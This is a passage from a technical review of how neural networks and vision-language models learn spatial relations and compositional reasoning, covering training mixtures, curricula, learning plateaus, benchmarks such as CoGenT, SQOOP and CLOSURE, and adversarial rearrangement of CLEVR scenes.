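Five of the ten models made no mistakes on the synthetic scenes, in single questions or in pairs. This is strong evidence that they compare positions, because the scenes with three shapes partly rule out the position shortcut. The three shapes are in a row or column, and the question can be about any two of them. If it is about the middle shape, that shape's position alone doesn't reveal which side the other one is on. A model that ignored the other shape would be right on only about five out of six of these scenes.

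Photographs are harder, and the paired scores show that the errors are not confined to a few difficult pictures. If a model's two answers in a pair were independent, its chance of getting both right would be its accuracy squared. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, that is 0.889 × 0.889, or 79%, close to the measured 81 and 78%. Knowing that the model got one question right is therefore little help in predicting whether it will get the reversed question right, though both are about the same two objects. All ten models have at most 14 billion parameters, so larger current models may well do better.

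Other synthetic tests are easier to pass without comparing anything. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the second shape is always at the centre of the image, so a model can answer from the first shape's position alone. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 99% of questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" Each image has three shapes, and exactly one of the other two is above the square. That shape is therefore the highest in the image, so the model could find it without looking for the square.

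Like the relation network, VLMs seem to depend on an explicit signal for position. Their image encoder gives each patch of the image a position code that marks its row and column. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored the horizontal part of this code without moving any pixels. In three models, 84 to 93% of answers to left-right questions then matched the model's answer for a mirrored image. When they instead mirrored the positions in the language model, this changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the mirrored image.

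These percentages overstate the effect, because there were only two possible answers and any disturbance can flip one. Shifting the code by half the image also changed most answers. Cui and colleagues therefore scrambled the columns at random and compared cases where this reversed the order of the two objects with cases where it didn't. Answers flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more often when the order was reversed. So the models determine left and right partly from the order in the position code, much as the relation network used its coordinate map.

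When researchers train a model from scratch, they can check that the test cases weren't in the training data. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained to match captions with one-dimensional scenes of one or two objects. The models learned "left" and "right" and applied them to pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training.

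Scored tests of superlatives are harder to find for current VLMs than tests of "left of". *Constella* (2026) includes some superlative questions, such as which of four named objects in a street scene is furthest to the right. In one example, the right answer is a small café sign at 78.6 on the horizontal scale, and the tempting wrong answer is a bicycle rack at 61.5. A model that misses the sign but compares the other three objects correctly will choose the rack. A wrong answer to a superlative question can come from a missed object as well as from a failed comparison. Asking the model to locate all four objects first would help distinguish the two.

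## Changing the mix and order of training examples

In 2018, Kuhnle and colleagues trained FiLM on relational statements for 100,000 iterations, and its accuracy stayed at chance. When they added simpler statements to the training data, its accuracy on relational statements reached about 95% with the same architecture and settings. A flat learning curve therefore doesn't show that a network can't learn a kind of statement. It is less clear which changes to the training reliably help, and whether longer training would have worked too.

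### Adding simpler statements

To test their idea that CLEVR's easy questions help a network learn the hard ones, Kuhnle and colleagues mixed the relational statements with the simpler two-object spatial ones. Accuracy on the relational statements rose from 50.6% to about 95%.

More training on relational statements can't explain the gain. With batches of 64, FiLM processes 6.4 million examples in 100,000 iterations. If half of them are two-object statements, only 3.2 million are relational, half as many as in the run that learned nothing.

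The result depended on the exact mixture, however. When 45% or 60% of the statements were simple, accuracy on the relational ones stayed at chance. Kuhnle and colleagues call these shares only slightly unbalanced, so the successful mixture was presumably close to half and half. It is odd that both failed, because if 45% was too few simple statements, 60% should have been enough, unless the remaining 40% was too few relational ones.

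Luck may be part of the explanation, since the researchers don't mention repeating these runs with other random starting weights. Kuhnle's thesis plots seven shares between 45% and 60%. If each run had a 70% chance of starting to learn in time, whatever the share, two or more of the seven would fail 67% of the time. Luck would be a less convincing explanation if only the two most extreme shares failed, because random failures could occur anywhere in the range. Several runs at each share would show whether the failures depend on the share or on luck.

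When Kuhnle and colleagues added negated relations, such as "not to the left of", to the relational statements, accuracy again stayed at chance, even with the two-object statements in the mixture.

### Broader mixtures

CLEVR mixes many kinds of question, so the researchers also tried broader combinations. Each contained existential, logical, number and quantifier statements, which FiLM can learn separately, plus one or more of the kinds it had failed to learn.

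| Difficult statements in the mixture | Did FiLM learn them? |
|---|---|
| Relational | yes |
| Comparative | yes |
| Superlative | yes |
| Comparative and superlative | yes |
| Relational and comparative | little or no improvement |
| Relational and superlative | little or no improvement |
| All three | little or no improvement |

FiLM learned superlatives even when the easier statements trained alongside them were about existence, number and proportion, none of which require comparing positions. This suggests that the easier statements taught it more general skills, such as recognising shapes and linking words to them.

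FiLM learned relational statements in a mixture where they made up only 20% of the total, assuming every kind had an equal share. A share of 40% was therefore not too small in itself, though the other statements in the two mixtures differed. Share alone cannot explain the results for comparatives either. On the same assumption, they made up a sixth of the mixture whether the other difficult kind was superlative or relational, but FiLM learned them only alongside superlatives.

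### Training on simple scenes first

Kuhnle and colleagues also tried a simple form of curriculum learning, in which a network trains on easy examples before hard ones. They took the FiLM model that had reached 85% on two-object statements after 100,000 iterations and trained it for another 100,000 on relational statements. It reached about 95%, with or without negated relations. Although the relational statements were harder than the two-object ones, the model passed 85% on them after about 20,000 iterations without negation and about 40,000 with it.

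Negated relations are the clearest evidence for pretraining, because training on the mixture had failed to teach them. But the pretrained network was trained for 200,000 iterations in total, twice as many as the network trained on the mixture, and its accuracy on the two-object statements was still rising when the first stage ended. Two controls are missing, a network trained for 200,000 iterations on the mixture and another trained that long on relational statements alone.

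### Overlapping shapes

Small changes to the images can also stop learning. At first, Kuhnle and colleagues let up to 25% of a shape's area overlap with other shapes. FiLM still reached 99.7% on existential statements but stayed near chance on number statements. They then lowered the limit:

| Maximum overlap | Accuracy on number statements |
|---|---|
| 25% | 55.2% |
| 17.5% | no improvement |
| 10% | slightly better |
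| 5% | about 73% |
| None | 99.6% |

They suggest that learning to recognise overlapping shapes may disrupt the rest of the training, because these shapes partly border on another colour, while shapes normally stand out against a black background. Overlap may also hurt counting especially, because two overlapping red squares can look like one red shape. The count would then be wrong, but "There is a red square" would still be true.

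FiLM could learn number statements with overlapping shapes when it also trained on existential statements with overlapping shapes, either beforehand or in the same training data. In Kuhnle's later experiments, with different settings and 200,000 iterations, FiLM reached about 90% on number statements with overlapping shapes without any simpler examples. The 55.2% result therefore depends on the combination of data, settings and training length.

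### Are large mixed data sets fragile?

Kuhnle and colleagues conclude that a single large data set may be an unreliable way to teach many skills at once. A mixture can work, but it can fail if it is too complex or its proportions are slightly wrong. They consider curriculum learning more robust. They also suggest that sensitivity to the training data may explain some failures that researchers usually blame on settings or random starting weights.

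Their experiments show that the mixture can matter a great deal. The support for their general conclusion is weaker, because they tested one architecture, with default settings chosen for CLEVR, and stopped every run at 100,000 iterations. That limit puts broad mixtures at a disadvantage, because FiLM processes only about 900,000 examples of each kind in an equal mixture of seven kinds of example, compared with 6.4 million when it trains on one kind alone. They also didn't vary the size of the data set, so it's unclear whether more data would have helped.

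CLEVR is a counterexample, since FiLM learned CLEVR's relational questions from one large mixture. But that training could last almost nine times as long, and the proportions in CLEVR's mixture may happen to be favourable.

The evidence that pretraining is more robust than mixing is also thin. Pretraining worked in all three reported cases (relational statements, relational statements with negation, and number statements with overlap), but the researchers tested mixing under many more conditions. They didn't try shorter pretraining or pretraining on less suitable statements, which might also have failed.

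### Would longer training be enough?

Researchers have since studied plateaus, long periods in which a network's error hardly falls before dropping suddenly. Most of these studies use transformers, the type of network behind language models, so they can suggest explanations for FiLM's results but can't confirm them.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to copy the first number in a list and then add each number to the one before it, modulo 17. For the list 3, 5, 16, the right output is 3, 8, 4. The network soon learned to copy the first number but got most of the sums wrong. During the plateau that followed, its error barely changed, but its attention was already shifting towards the numbers it needed to add. The plateau became shorter when the researchers artificially strengthened attention to those numbers and longer when they weakened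 it. A network can therefore be making progress while its error is flat, although a flat error doesn't guarantee that it is.

The length of a plateau also depends on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined language models of five sizes, with ten sets of random starting weights for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Models of the same size learned it at very different times. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones hadn't after 143,000 steps. If FiLM's training is similarly variable, a single failed run is weak evidence against the architecture.

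More varied training data can shorten a plateau. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer a rule from a sequence of examples. In one task, each input had ten values of 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of two of them; the network had to work out which two. Trained on this task alone, it didn't learn within a million steps. With one other task in the mixture, it left the plateau after an average of 26,500 steps, and with five others, after 2,300. The total number of examples per step stayed the same, so with six tasks the network learned faster despite seeing a sixth as many examples of this task in each step.

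This resembles FiLM's success with mixtures, but Kim and colleagues found much less fragility. Plateaus also became shorter when one task made up half of the data and four others an eighth each. However, mixing didn't help their network learn a task based on randomly generated grammars.

They also took networks that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another. The second plateau was usually shorter, which suggests that the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn. Shared structure may also explain why two-object statements helped FiLM with relations such as "darker", even though those statements never contain such relations. Both kinds of statement require the network to find two objects and keep track of which is which.

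During its plateau on the product task, the network scored about 55% rather than 50% because it had learned the best way to answer without using the examples in the sequence. FiLM's 52.9% on comparatives could have a similar cause if some answers were slightly easier to guess without comparing the two objects.

Longer training doesn't always help if the mixture is unsuitable. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after training 16 times longer, by which point it had processed each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. The researchers found a similar threshold when the model had to calculate the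 slope of a line.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Below the threshold, the model reduces its total error more by using that capacity for web text. This explanation doesn't fit FiLM's failure on relational statements, because FiLM failed even when they were the only kind in its training data, and the same architecture later learned them. But the study shows that a small change in the mixture can produce learning that much longer training can't.

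The optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, also affects how long plateaus last. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), the optimiser Adam ended plateaus up to almost a hundred times sooner than plain gradient descent on the hardest versions of a task.

### Does the order matter?

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of times each example was shown the same across all training orders, which the FiLM experiments did not. People and small networks had to sort eight drawings of bugs into two groups. Six drawings followed a simple rule, and two were exceptions. The table gives the percentage of learners who followed both the rule and the exceptions at the end.

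| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more frequent | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Constant mixture | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Exceptions become less frequent | 19.4 | 29.2 |

With only 63 to 72 networks in each group, the 10-point gap between the first two rows could be chance. But starting with the rule improved accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings that the researchers tried, so the order can matter even when the examples are the same. Rubruck and colleagues note that curricula don't reliably help deep networks in general, and that they chose a noisy network partly because they expected a curriculum to affect it.

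A poorly chosen order can lower accuracy. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of ordering training text for language models. Starting with text full of rare words lowered accuracy on "superlative quantifiers" by about 14 points compared with random order. Despite the name, these are phrases such as "at least" and "at most", and the test covers grammar, not images.

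A staged curriculum is not always necessary. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a language model learned step-by-step computations from a single mixture of all the stages, with added hints about the length of the answer, so there was no need to decide when to move from one stage to the next. Examples of intermediate difficulty may be important in such a mixture. According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), which analyses reinforcement learning on tasks of mixed length, a large gap in difficulty between levels leads to a long plateau in performance followed by a sudden rise.

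### Synthetic training data for vision-language models

*Euclid* (2024) describes the closest parallel in a VLM to the FiLM experiments. The model had to read computer-generated geometry diagrams and name the other points on a given line. It didn't learn the task when trained only on the most complex diagrams, but it did when trained on the same number of complex diagrams plus easy and medium ones. Accuracy on the complex diagrams stayed flat for about the first 20,000 examples, while accuracy on the others was already rising.

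A staged curriculum was faster still. The model moved to the next level once it reached 99% accuracy on the current one, but the training data always included some examples from the other levels. This combines the two approaches that Kuhnle and colleagues compared, and it might be worth trying with FiLM.

The comparison has limits. Each run lasted only 1,500 steps, so the model might have learned the complex diagrams on their own with more time. Training was also so unstable that the researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the best run, which shows what a method can achieve but not how reliably.

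Later projects mostly start from VLMs that already have some of the skill. For *VisionFoundry* (2026), Zhou, Yin and colleagues had one AI model write questions, answers and image descriptions, another generate the images, and a third check that they matched. They made 1,000 examples for each of ten tasks, including spatial relations and depth order, and fine-tuned three VLMs on all 10,000. Every model improved on all five tests of visual perception. On CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth and distance, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 66.0% to 76.5%, averaged over four runs, while Llama-3.2-11B's rose only from 74.4% to 75.3%.

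Zhou and colleagues also found that performance levelled off after about eight epochs when they used 1,000 examples of a single task, but after fewer epochs with all ten tasks. Eight epochs of 1,000 examples is 8,000 presentations, fewer than in one epoch of the full set, so the result doesn't show that variety speeds up learning.

*SpatialLadder* (2025) reports an average gain of 23.4% for a small VLM trained first to locate objects, then to answer spatial questions, and finally with reinforcement learning. That figure combines the effects of new data, a particular order and a different training method, so it can't show how much the order contributed.

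*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* reports that small models' accuracy on new pairs of objects rose with the number of object types in training, while more arrangements of the same objects had little effect. Generating more scenes with the same few objects may therefore help less than the number of scenes suggests.

### What to try when a curve stays flat

The easiest check is to break the score down by the wording of the statement and the number of objects in the scene. An average score can hide, for example, that a network has learned to compare colours but not shapes.

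Next, the experimenter can repeat the run with different starting weights. If a set-up has a 30% chance of success, five runs will all fail only 17% of the time, and ten runs 3%. Some of these runs should also continue well past the original limit, since more runs won't help if the limit is too short for all of them.

If the curve is still flat, it makes sense to add simpler examples in several proportions, or to train on them first. These could have fewer objects, no overlap or statements that mention only one shape. The test set must stay the same, because adding easy examples to it would raise the average even if the network learned only those. If one of these methods works, the network can represent what the task requires. To find out why it failed before, the experimenter needs to compare the methods after the same total number of iterations, including any pretraining.

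## Testing new combinations and altered scenes

A network can learn a data set almost perfectly and still depend on regularities that hold only there. Three kinds of test can expose this. The first uses images with new pairs of colour and shape to check whether the network recognises each attribute on its own. The second combines familiar phrases in new ways to check whether it has learned the parts of a question. The third moves objects to check whether its answer depends on something irrelevant.

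### New pairs of colour and shape

CoGenT, short for Compositional Generalization Test, is a version of CLEVR with two conditions. Condition A limits cubes to grey, blue, brown and yellow, and cylinders to red, green, purple and cyan. Condition B swaps these two sets of colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions. Researchers train a network on A and test it on both.

In the original 2016 experiment, the stacked-attention network named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A but only 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognise the colours, but it had learned which ones to expect on cubes and on cylinders. This bias was only partial, because a network that ruled out every unfamiliar pair would have scored 0% in condition B. On questions about the material of cubes and cylinders, the network's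 accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and that of the other networks did not fall.

Networks with near-perfect scores on CLEVR also lost accuracy. The table, from Perez and colleagues, shows overall percentage accuracy before and after further training on 30,000 examples from condition B.

| Model | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
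| Module network, 18,000 programs | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |

The further training raised FiLM's accuracy on condition B but lowered it on condition A. If FiLM had learned that colour and shape are independent, it should have been accurate on both. It seems instead to have replaced one set of associations between colour and shape with the other, although networks often forget earlier training for other reasons too.

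Two later designs did somewhat better in condition B without further training. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports 83.5%, and *Linguistically Driven Graph Capsule Network for Visual Question Reasoning* (2020) reports 84.1%. The 2020 paper also reports 63.9% for NS-VQA when it receives no extra training signals.

Yi and colleagues traced NS-VQA's failure to the part that recognises attributes, which had learned to classify shape by colour. They retrained only this part, on 4,000 images from condition A and 1,000 from condition B, and the whole system then worked well. The question parser and the program that computes the answer needed no change.

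The same confusion appears in a model that detects the objects a text mentions. *MDETR* (2021) reports that the model's accuracy on questions about shape fell from 99.98% to 34.68%. The errors were probably systematic, although guessing among three shapes would give similar accuracy. A model that recognises spheres but infers the shape of every other object from its colour would call each red cube a cylinder. It would score about a third because it would be right about all the spheres and wrong about everything else.

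Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj take such drops as a sign that models rely heavily on which attributes occur together. That description is right, but the training data did little to discourage this reliance. In condition A, "cylinder" could mean a shape or "anything red, green, purple or cyan that isn't a sphere", and both rules fit every training image. CoGenT therefore shows which rule a network tends to learn, but not whether it could learn the other one.

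A model's design can make it more likely to use the right rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) describes a model that also classified shapes by colour when it learned its concepts directly from condition A. With a separate, pretrained and fixed component for each attribute, it scored 98.8% in condition A and 98.9% in condition B. Because of the pretraining, this result doesn't show that a network can learn to separate the attributes using condition A alone.

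Some of FiLM's errors came from how it processed the question. The question affects FiLM only through the scales and offsets, so Perez and colleagues tried to calculate the right ones for unfamiliar combinations. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", they took the values for cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. They could apply this method to about a third of the questions in condition B, and accuracy on these rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. The image features had not changed, so they must have contained information that the original scales and offsets did not use. Perez and colleagues say that the model had learned that cubes are not cyan, which is true of every image in condition A.

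Results on new pairs can also vary greatly between runs. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares image-recognition networks on familiar and unfamiliar combinations in CLEVR. Almost all the networks scored 100% on familiar combinations. On unfamiliar ones, ResNet-18 averaged 94.3%, while the much deeper ResNet-152 averaged 33.3%, with a standard error of 33.3 points. If there were three runs, two must have scored 0% and one almost 100%, so a researcher who trained ResNet-152 only once could have reported either result.

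### How "red square" can come to mean "false"

Two studies that withheld combinations in ShapeWorld got opposite results. In 2018, Kuhnle and colleagues withheld six shape-colour pairs, such as red squares and green triangles, and FiLM lost almost no accuracy on most of the statements it had learned. They note that CoGenT is harder because it withholds more pairs for each shape and colour. In CoGenT, cubes and cylinders each lack four of the eight colours, whereas no shape in the 2018 data lacked more than one.

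In the later thesis, Kuhnle withheld 13 pairs, and every network scored 28 to 30% on statements that named one of them. Guessing would have given 50%, so the networks had learned something that did not hold in the test.

The cause is the wording cue in the training data, where statements that mention a red square are never true. A network that rejects all such statements gets them all right on the validation set, which also has no red squares, but gets the true ones wrong on the test set.

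A network that rejected every statement naming a withheld pair would still score 50% on them if half were true. A score of 28 to 30% suggests that about 70% were true, and a rough calculation supports this. In the main existential data set, 7.5% of the validation statements named a withheld pair, and all of these were false. Suppose that false statements naming a withheld pair also made up 7.5% of the test set, and that the network rejected every statement naming such a pair. With an accuracy of 29% on these statements, they would make up about 26% of the test set (7.5 ÷ 0.29), and about 18% of the test set would be true statements that the network rejected. If half of all test statements were true, the network would answer "false" 68% of the time. Kuhnle reports 67 to 68% for every network except CNN+LSTM, which answered "false" 62% of the time. The networks showed no such bias on the validation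 set.

However, the wording cue doesn't explain all the errors. FiLM's accuracy on existential statements that mention only a shape, such as "There is a square", fell from 95% on the validation set to 68% on the test set, even though these statements don't name a withheld pair. Its accuracy on statements that mention only a colour remained perfect. FiLM probably failed to recognise some red squares as squares, much as NS-VQA misclassified shapes in unfamiliar colours.

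Withholding more pairs lowered FiLM's test accuracy only slightly. On scenes without overlap, it scored 85% when Kuhnle withheld six pairs and 79% when he withheld ten or more, while its validation accuracy stayed at 99%. The 2018 network had scored 99.9% on the test set with six pairs withheld, so the number of withheld pairs can't explain most of the difference between the studies. The older generator may not have put withheld pairs into false training statements, and the settings also differed.

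Researchers could test vision and wording separately. They could pair "There is a square" with scenes in which the only square is red, to check whether the network recognises the shape. Training on a second set that never contains the phrase "red square" would show how much of the failure comes from the learned rejection.

### New pairs in the question

When a network fails on unfamiliar images, it is hard to tell whether it misread the picture or the question. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem with SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), a data set in which each image shows five of 36 letters and digits at random positions. Each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another, for instance "Is A left of B?"

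All 36 objects appear in the training images, but the training questions pair each left-hand object with only k right-hand ones. With k = 1, for example, B might be the only object paired with A in training questions about whether A is left of something. There are then 36 × 4 = 144 different training questions, and the test consists of the other 4,896. Every training set has a million examples, so a smaller k gives more images per question without reducing the amount of training.

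Both named objects are always in the image, along with distractors. If the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, A is still left of some other object, and something else is left of B. The network therefore can't answer by finding just one of the two named objects.

With k = 35, the training set contained every possible question, and FiLM and MAC were each wrong on less than 1% of the test questions. With k = 1, FiLM was wrong on 35% and MAC on 14%. CNN+LSTM and the relation network failed to learn the task even with many pairs, so the test does not measure how they generalise.

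MAC's average combines two different outcomes. Three of 15 runs had an error rate of about 0.5%. In these runs, one of MAC's steps focused on the first object word and another on the second. The other runs, with the same architecture and data, didn't learn such a clear division. With k = 1, the first word determines the second, so the network can do well in training without processing both words separately.

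A module network made almost no errors, even at k = 1, when one module processed the first object, another processed the second, and a third combined their results according to the relation. The same modules connected in a chain scored barely above chance on new pairs, although they scored well when the training set included all pairs.

This success depended on the knowledge of the task that researchers built into the network. When the network had to learn which connections to use and started with a 10% probability for the right structure, its error rate at k = 1 was 32 to 48%, depending on the type of module. When it started at 90%, the error rate was below 1%. In another version, the structure was fixed but each module had to learn which words to use. That network averaged 27% errors at k = 1, but with k = 2, nine of ten runs were almost perfect. A little more variety in the training questions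 can make up for missing prior knowledge.

Later studies have adapted or reused SQOOP. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) describes a harder version in which each image shows only the two objects in the question, so the new pairs are absent from the training images as well as the training questions. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) uses SQOOP to control how much recombination a task requires, but cautions that high accuracy on such simple spatial questions is not evidence of compositional reasoning in general.

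### CLOSURE

SQOOP recombines single words, while CLOSURE recombines phrases from CLEVR. CLEVR has questions with phrases such as "the same size as the cube", but only in certain positions. For CLOSURE, Bahdanau and colleagues put these matching phrases where CLEVR allows only spatial ones such as "left of the cube". The words and the kind of image stay the same. There are seven tests with 3,600 questions each:

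| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Match containing position | Is there a cube that is the same size as the ball left of the cylinder? |
| Position containing match | Is there a cube behind the ball that is the same size as the cylinder? |
| Comparison | There is a cube that is the same size as the ball; does it match the cylinder in colour? |
| Comparison with position | There is a cube that is the same size as the ball; does it match the cylinder behind the block in colour? |
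| "And" | What colour is the cube that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cylinder? |
| "Or" | How many things are spheres or cubes that are the same colour as the cylinder? |
| "Or" with position | How many things are spheres behind the block or cubes that are the same colour as the cylinder? |

Take the "or" question and a scene with a red cylinder, a red cube, a blue cube and a green sphere. The program works as follows:

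| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Select the spheres | green sphere |
| Select the cylinder | red cylinder |
| Select the other objects of the same colour | red cube |
| Keep only the cubes | red cube |
| Combine with the spheres | green sphere, red cube |
| Count | 2 |

For the familiar CLEVR question "How many things are spheres or cubes left of the cylinder?", only the third step differs. The English is ambiguous, since a person might apply "the same colour as the cylinder" to the spheres too and answer 1, but the networks had learned to resolve the same ambiguity in CLEVR's own "or" questions. On the most similar CLEVR questions, FiLM scored 91% and MAC 95%.

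The next table gives accuracy in per cent after training on CLEVR alone. In the columns headed "correct programs", the network received the right program for each question instead of generating its own.

| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Module network | Module network, correct programs | Vector modules, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match containing position | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
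| Position containing match | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| Comparison with position | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| "And" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| "Or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| "Or" with position | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

The scores are worse than they look, because guessing does well on some of these tests. The "or" questions have three equally common answers (1, 2 and 3), so guessing gives 33%, and FiLM, at 34%, had almost no ability to answer them. On both comparison tests, which use yes-or-no questions, guessing gives about 50%, and FiLM and MAC scored only 15 to 16 points above that. On the "and" questions, guessing would give about 37% if size, material, shape and colour came up equally often.

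MAC scored 75% on the "or" test, well above guessing but 20 points below its score on similar CLEVR questions. The figure is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was 13 points. The table reports a reimplementation of MAC, and the original code scored 58% on the same test.

NS-VQA can fail even though ordinary code carries out its programs, because a neural network first has to translate the question into a program, and its training questions never joined a matching phrase with "and" or "or". If the network writes the wrong program, the code can count and compare correctly and still give the wrong answer. NS-VQA's score on "or" had a standard deviation of 28 points, so some runs must have translated these questions much better than others.

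The ordinary module network's second problem was that it did badly on the "or" tests even with correct programs. Its modules pass large grids of features to one another. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that these grids carry so much detail that a module comes to depend on the particular modules around it in training. They designed modules that pass on a single vector instead, and these did far better in new arrangements. Two other variants that kept the grids also fell short, which supports this explanation. It is unclear why a similar network with grids had generalised perfectly on SQOOP.

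The researchers then added 36 examples of each test, 252 in all, to the CLEVR training data and repeated them 300 times. MAC's accuracy rose to 91% on "or", 93% on "and" and 81% on comparisons. On six of the seven tests, it was still about 3 to 19 points lower than on similar CLEVR questions. NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven tests when the examples came with programs. Without programs, it reached almost 100% on six tests but only 51% on "and". NS-VQA then has to try out programs itself and learn from those that give the right answer. The right kind of program for "and" was so improbable that the model never tried one.

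The large improvement from so few examples suggests that the networks already had most of the necessary skills. But the new questions came from the same seven templates as the examples, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks now combine phrases freely. Leaving one template out of the repair and testing on it would show whether the improvement carries over to a new template.

### Moving objects without changing the answer

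*Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) keeps the question the same but changes the scene. It sets up a game between a trained CLEVR model and an adversary, a network that moves the scene's objects to make the model answer incorrectly. The adversary can't change the objects' colours, shapes, sizes or number.

For each move, a program checks that the new scene obeys CLEVR's rules and that the correct answer to the question has not changed. If so, the software renders the scene and the model answers again. The adversary's reward is 1 if a correct answer becomes wrong, 0.1 if a wrong answer changes, −0.1 if the answer stays the same, and −0.8 if the new scene is invalid. The adversary learns only from the model's answers and has no access to the model's internal values.

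The researchers trained separate adversaries on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 questions, with 30 runs for each size. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, that remained when the adversary received exact lists of the objects.

| Model | On CLEVR | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 72.1 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.2 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
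| Relation network | 93.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Module network | 96.9 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| TbD, a later module network | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| Transformer with exact object lists | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Every model lost between 5 and 13 points with ten questions, but only 1 to 3 points with 1,000. The adversary could thus find weaknesses in particular scenes but no method that works on most scenes. An adversary that saw only the images was much weaker, leaving FiLM at 93.6% even with ten questions.

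Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer in the last row also made more mistakes, even though it received the objects' exact attributes and positions. When MDETR failed, it had usually identified all the objects correctly. Questions about counting and existence were the most vulnerable.

The altered scenes appear to stay within what the models saw in training. Each scene meets the same conditions as a normal CLEVR scene, including limits on position, minimum distances between objects and at least 200 visible pixels per object. Without these limits, the adversary soon learned to spread the objects so far apart that they looked tiny. Mouselinos and colleagues also ran an object detector on scenes before and after the changes, and it detected the same objects in every pair. In a small survey with 20 pairs of scenes, people recognised 91% of the cases in which the right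 answer had stayed the same.

These checks show that CLEVR's generator could have produced each scene, but not that it would often produce similar ones. For example, the adversary tended to put objects close together when it was run against the transformer with exact object lists. The drops in accuracy therefore measure how a model does on scenes chosen to mislead it, not its error rate on ordinary new scenes. Scenes that mislead a model are still counterexamples to the claim that it follows the truth condition, because the condition also applies to crowded scenes.

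To find out how rare such failures are, the researchers also moved objects at random, with up to 5,000 attempts per question. Accuracy hardly changed, and FiLM still scored 95.8%. This score is hard to interpret. If it counts only questions that FiLM answered correctly on every attempt, it should be much lower, because a network that is wrong on 4% of ordinary scenes should fail at least once in 5,000 attempts on most questions, unless its errors depend on the question and hardly at all on the arrangement. If the score is an average over all attempts, it only confirms FiLM's usual accuracy.

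Adding altered scenes to the relation network's training data made the network only marginally more robust and slightly less accurate on normal CLEVR questions.

### Repeats and variants in current models

Tests of the strongest current models seldom use CLEVR scenes, but they can use the same principle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions, 58% of them with images. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or visual details but require the same skill. Unlike the adversary's changes, these may change the right answer.

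The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They calculated single-try accuracy and a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
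| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter score. Some of this gap is expected, because 97.8% accuracy would give a stricter score of only 70% if all 16 answers were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher, at 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

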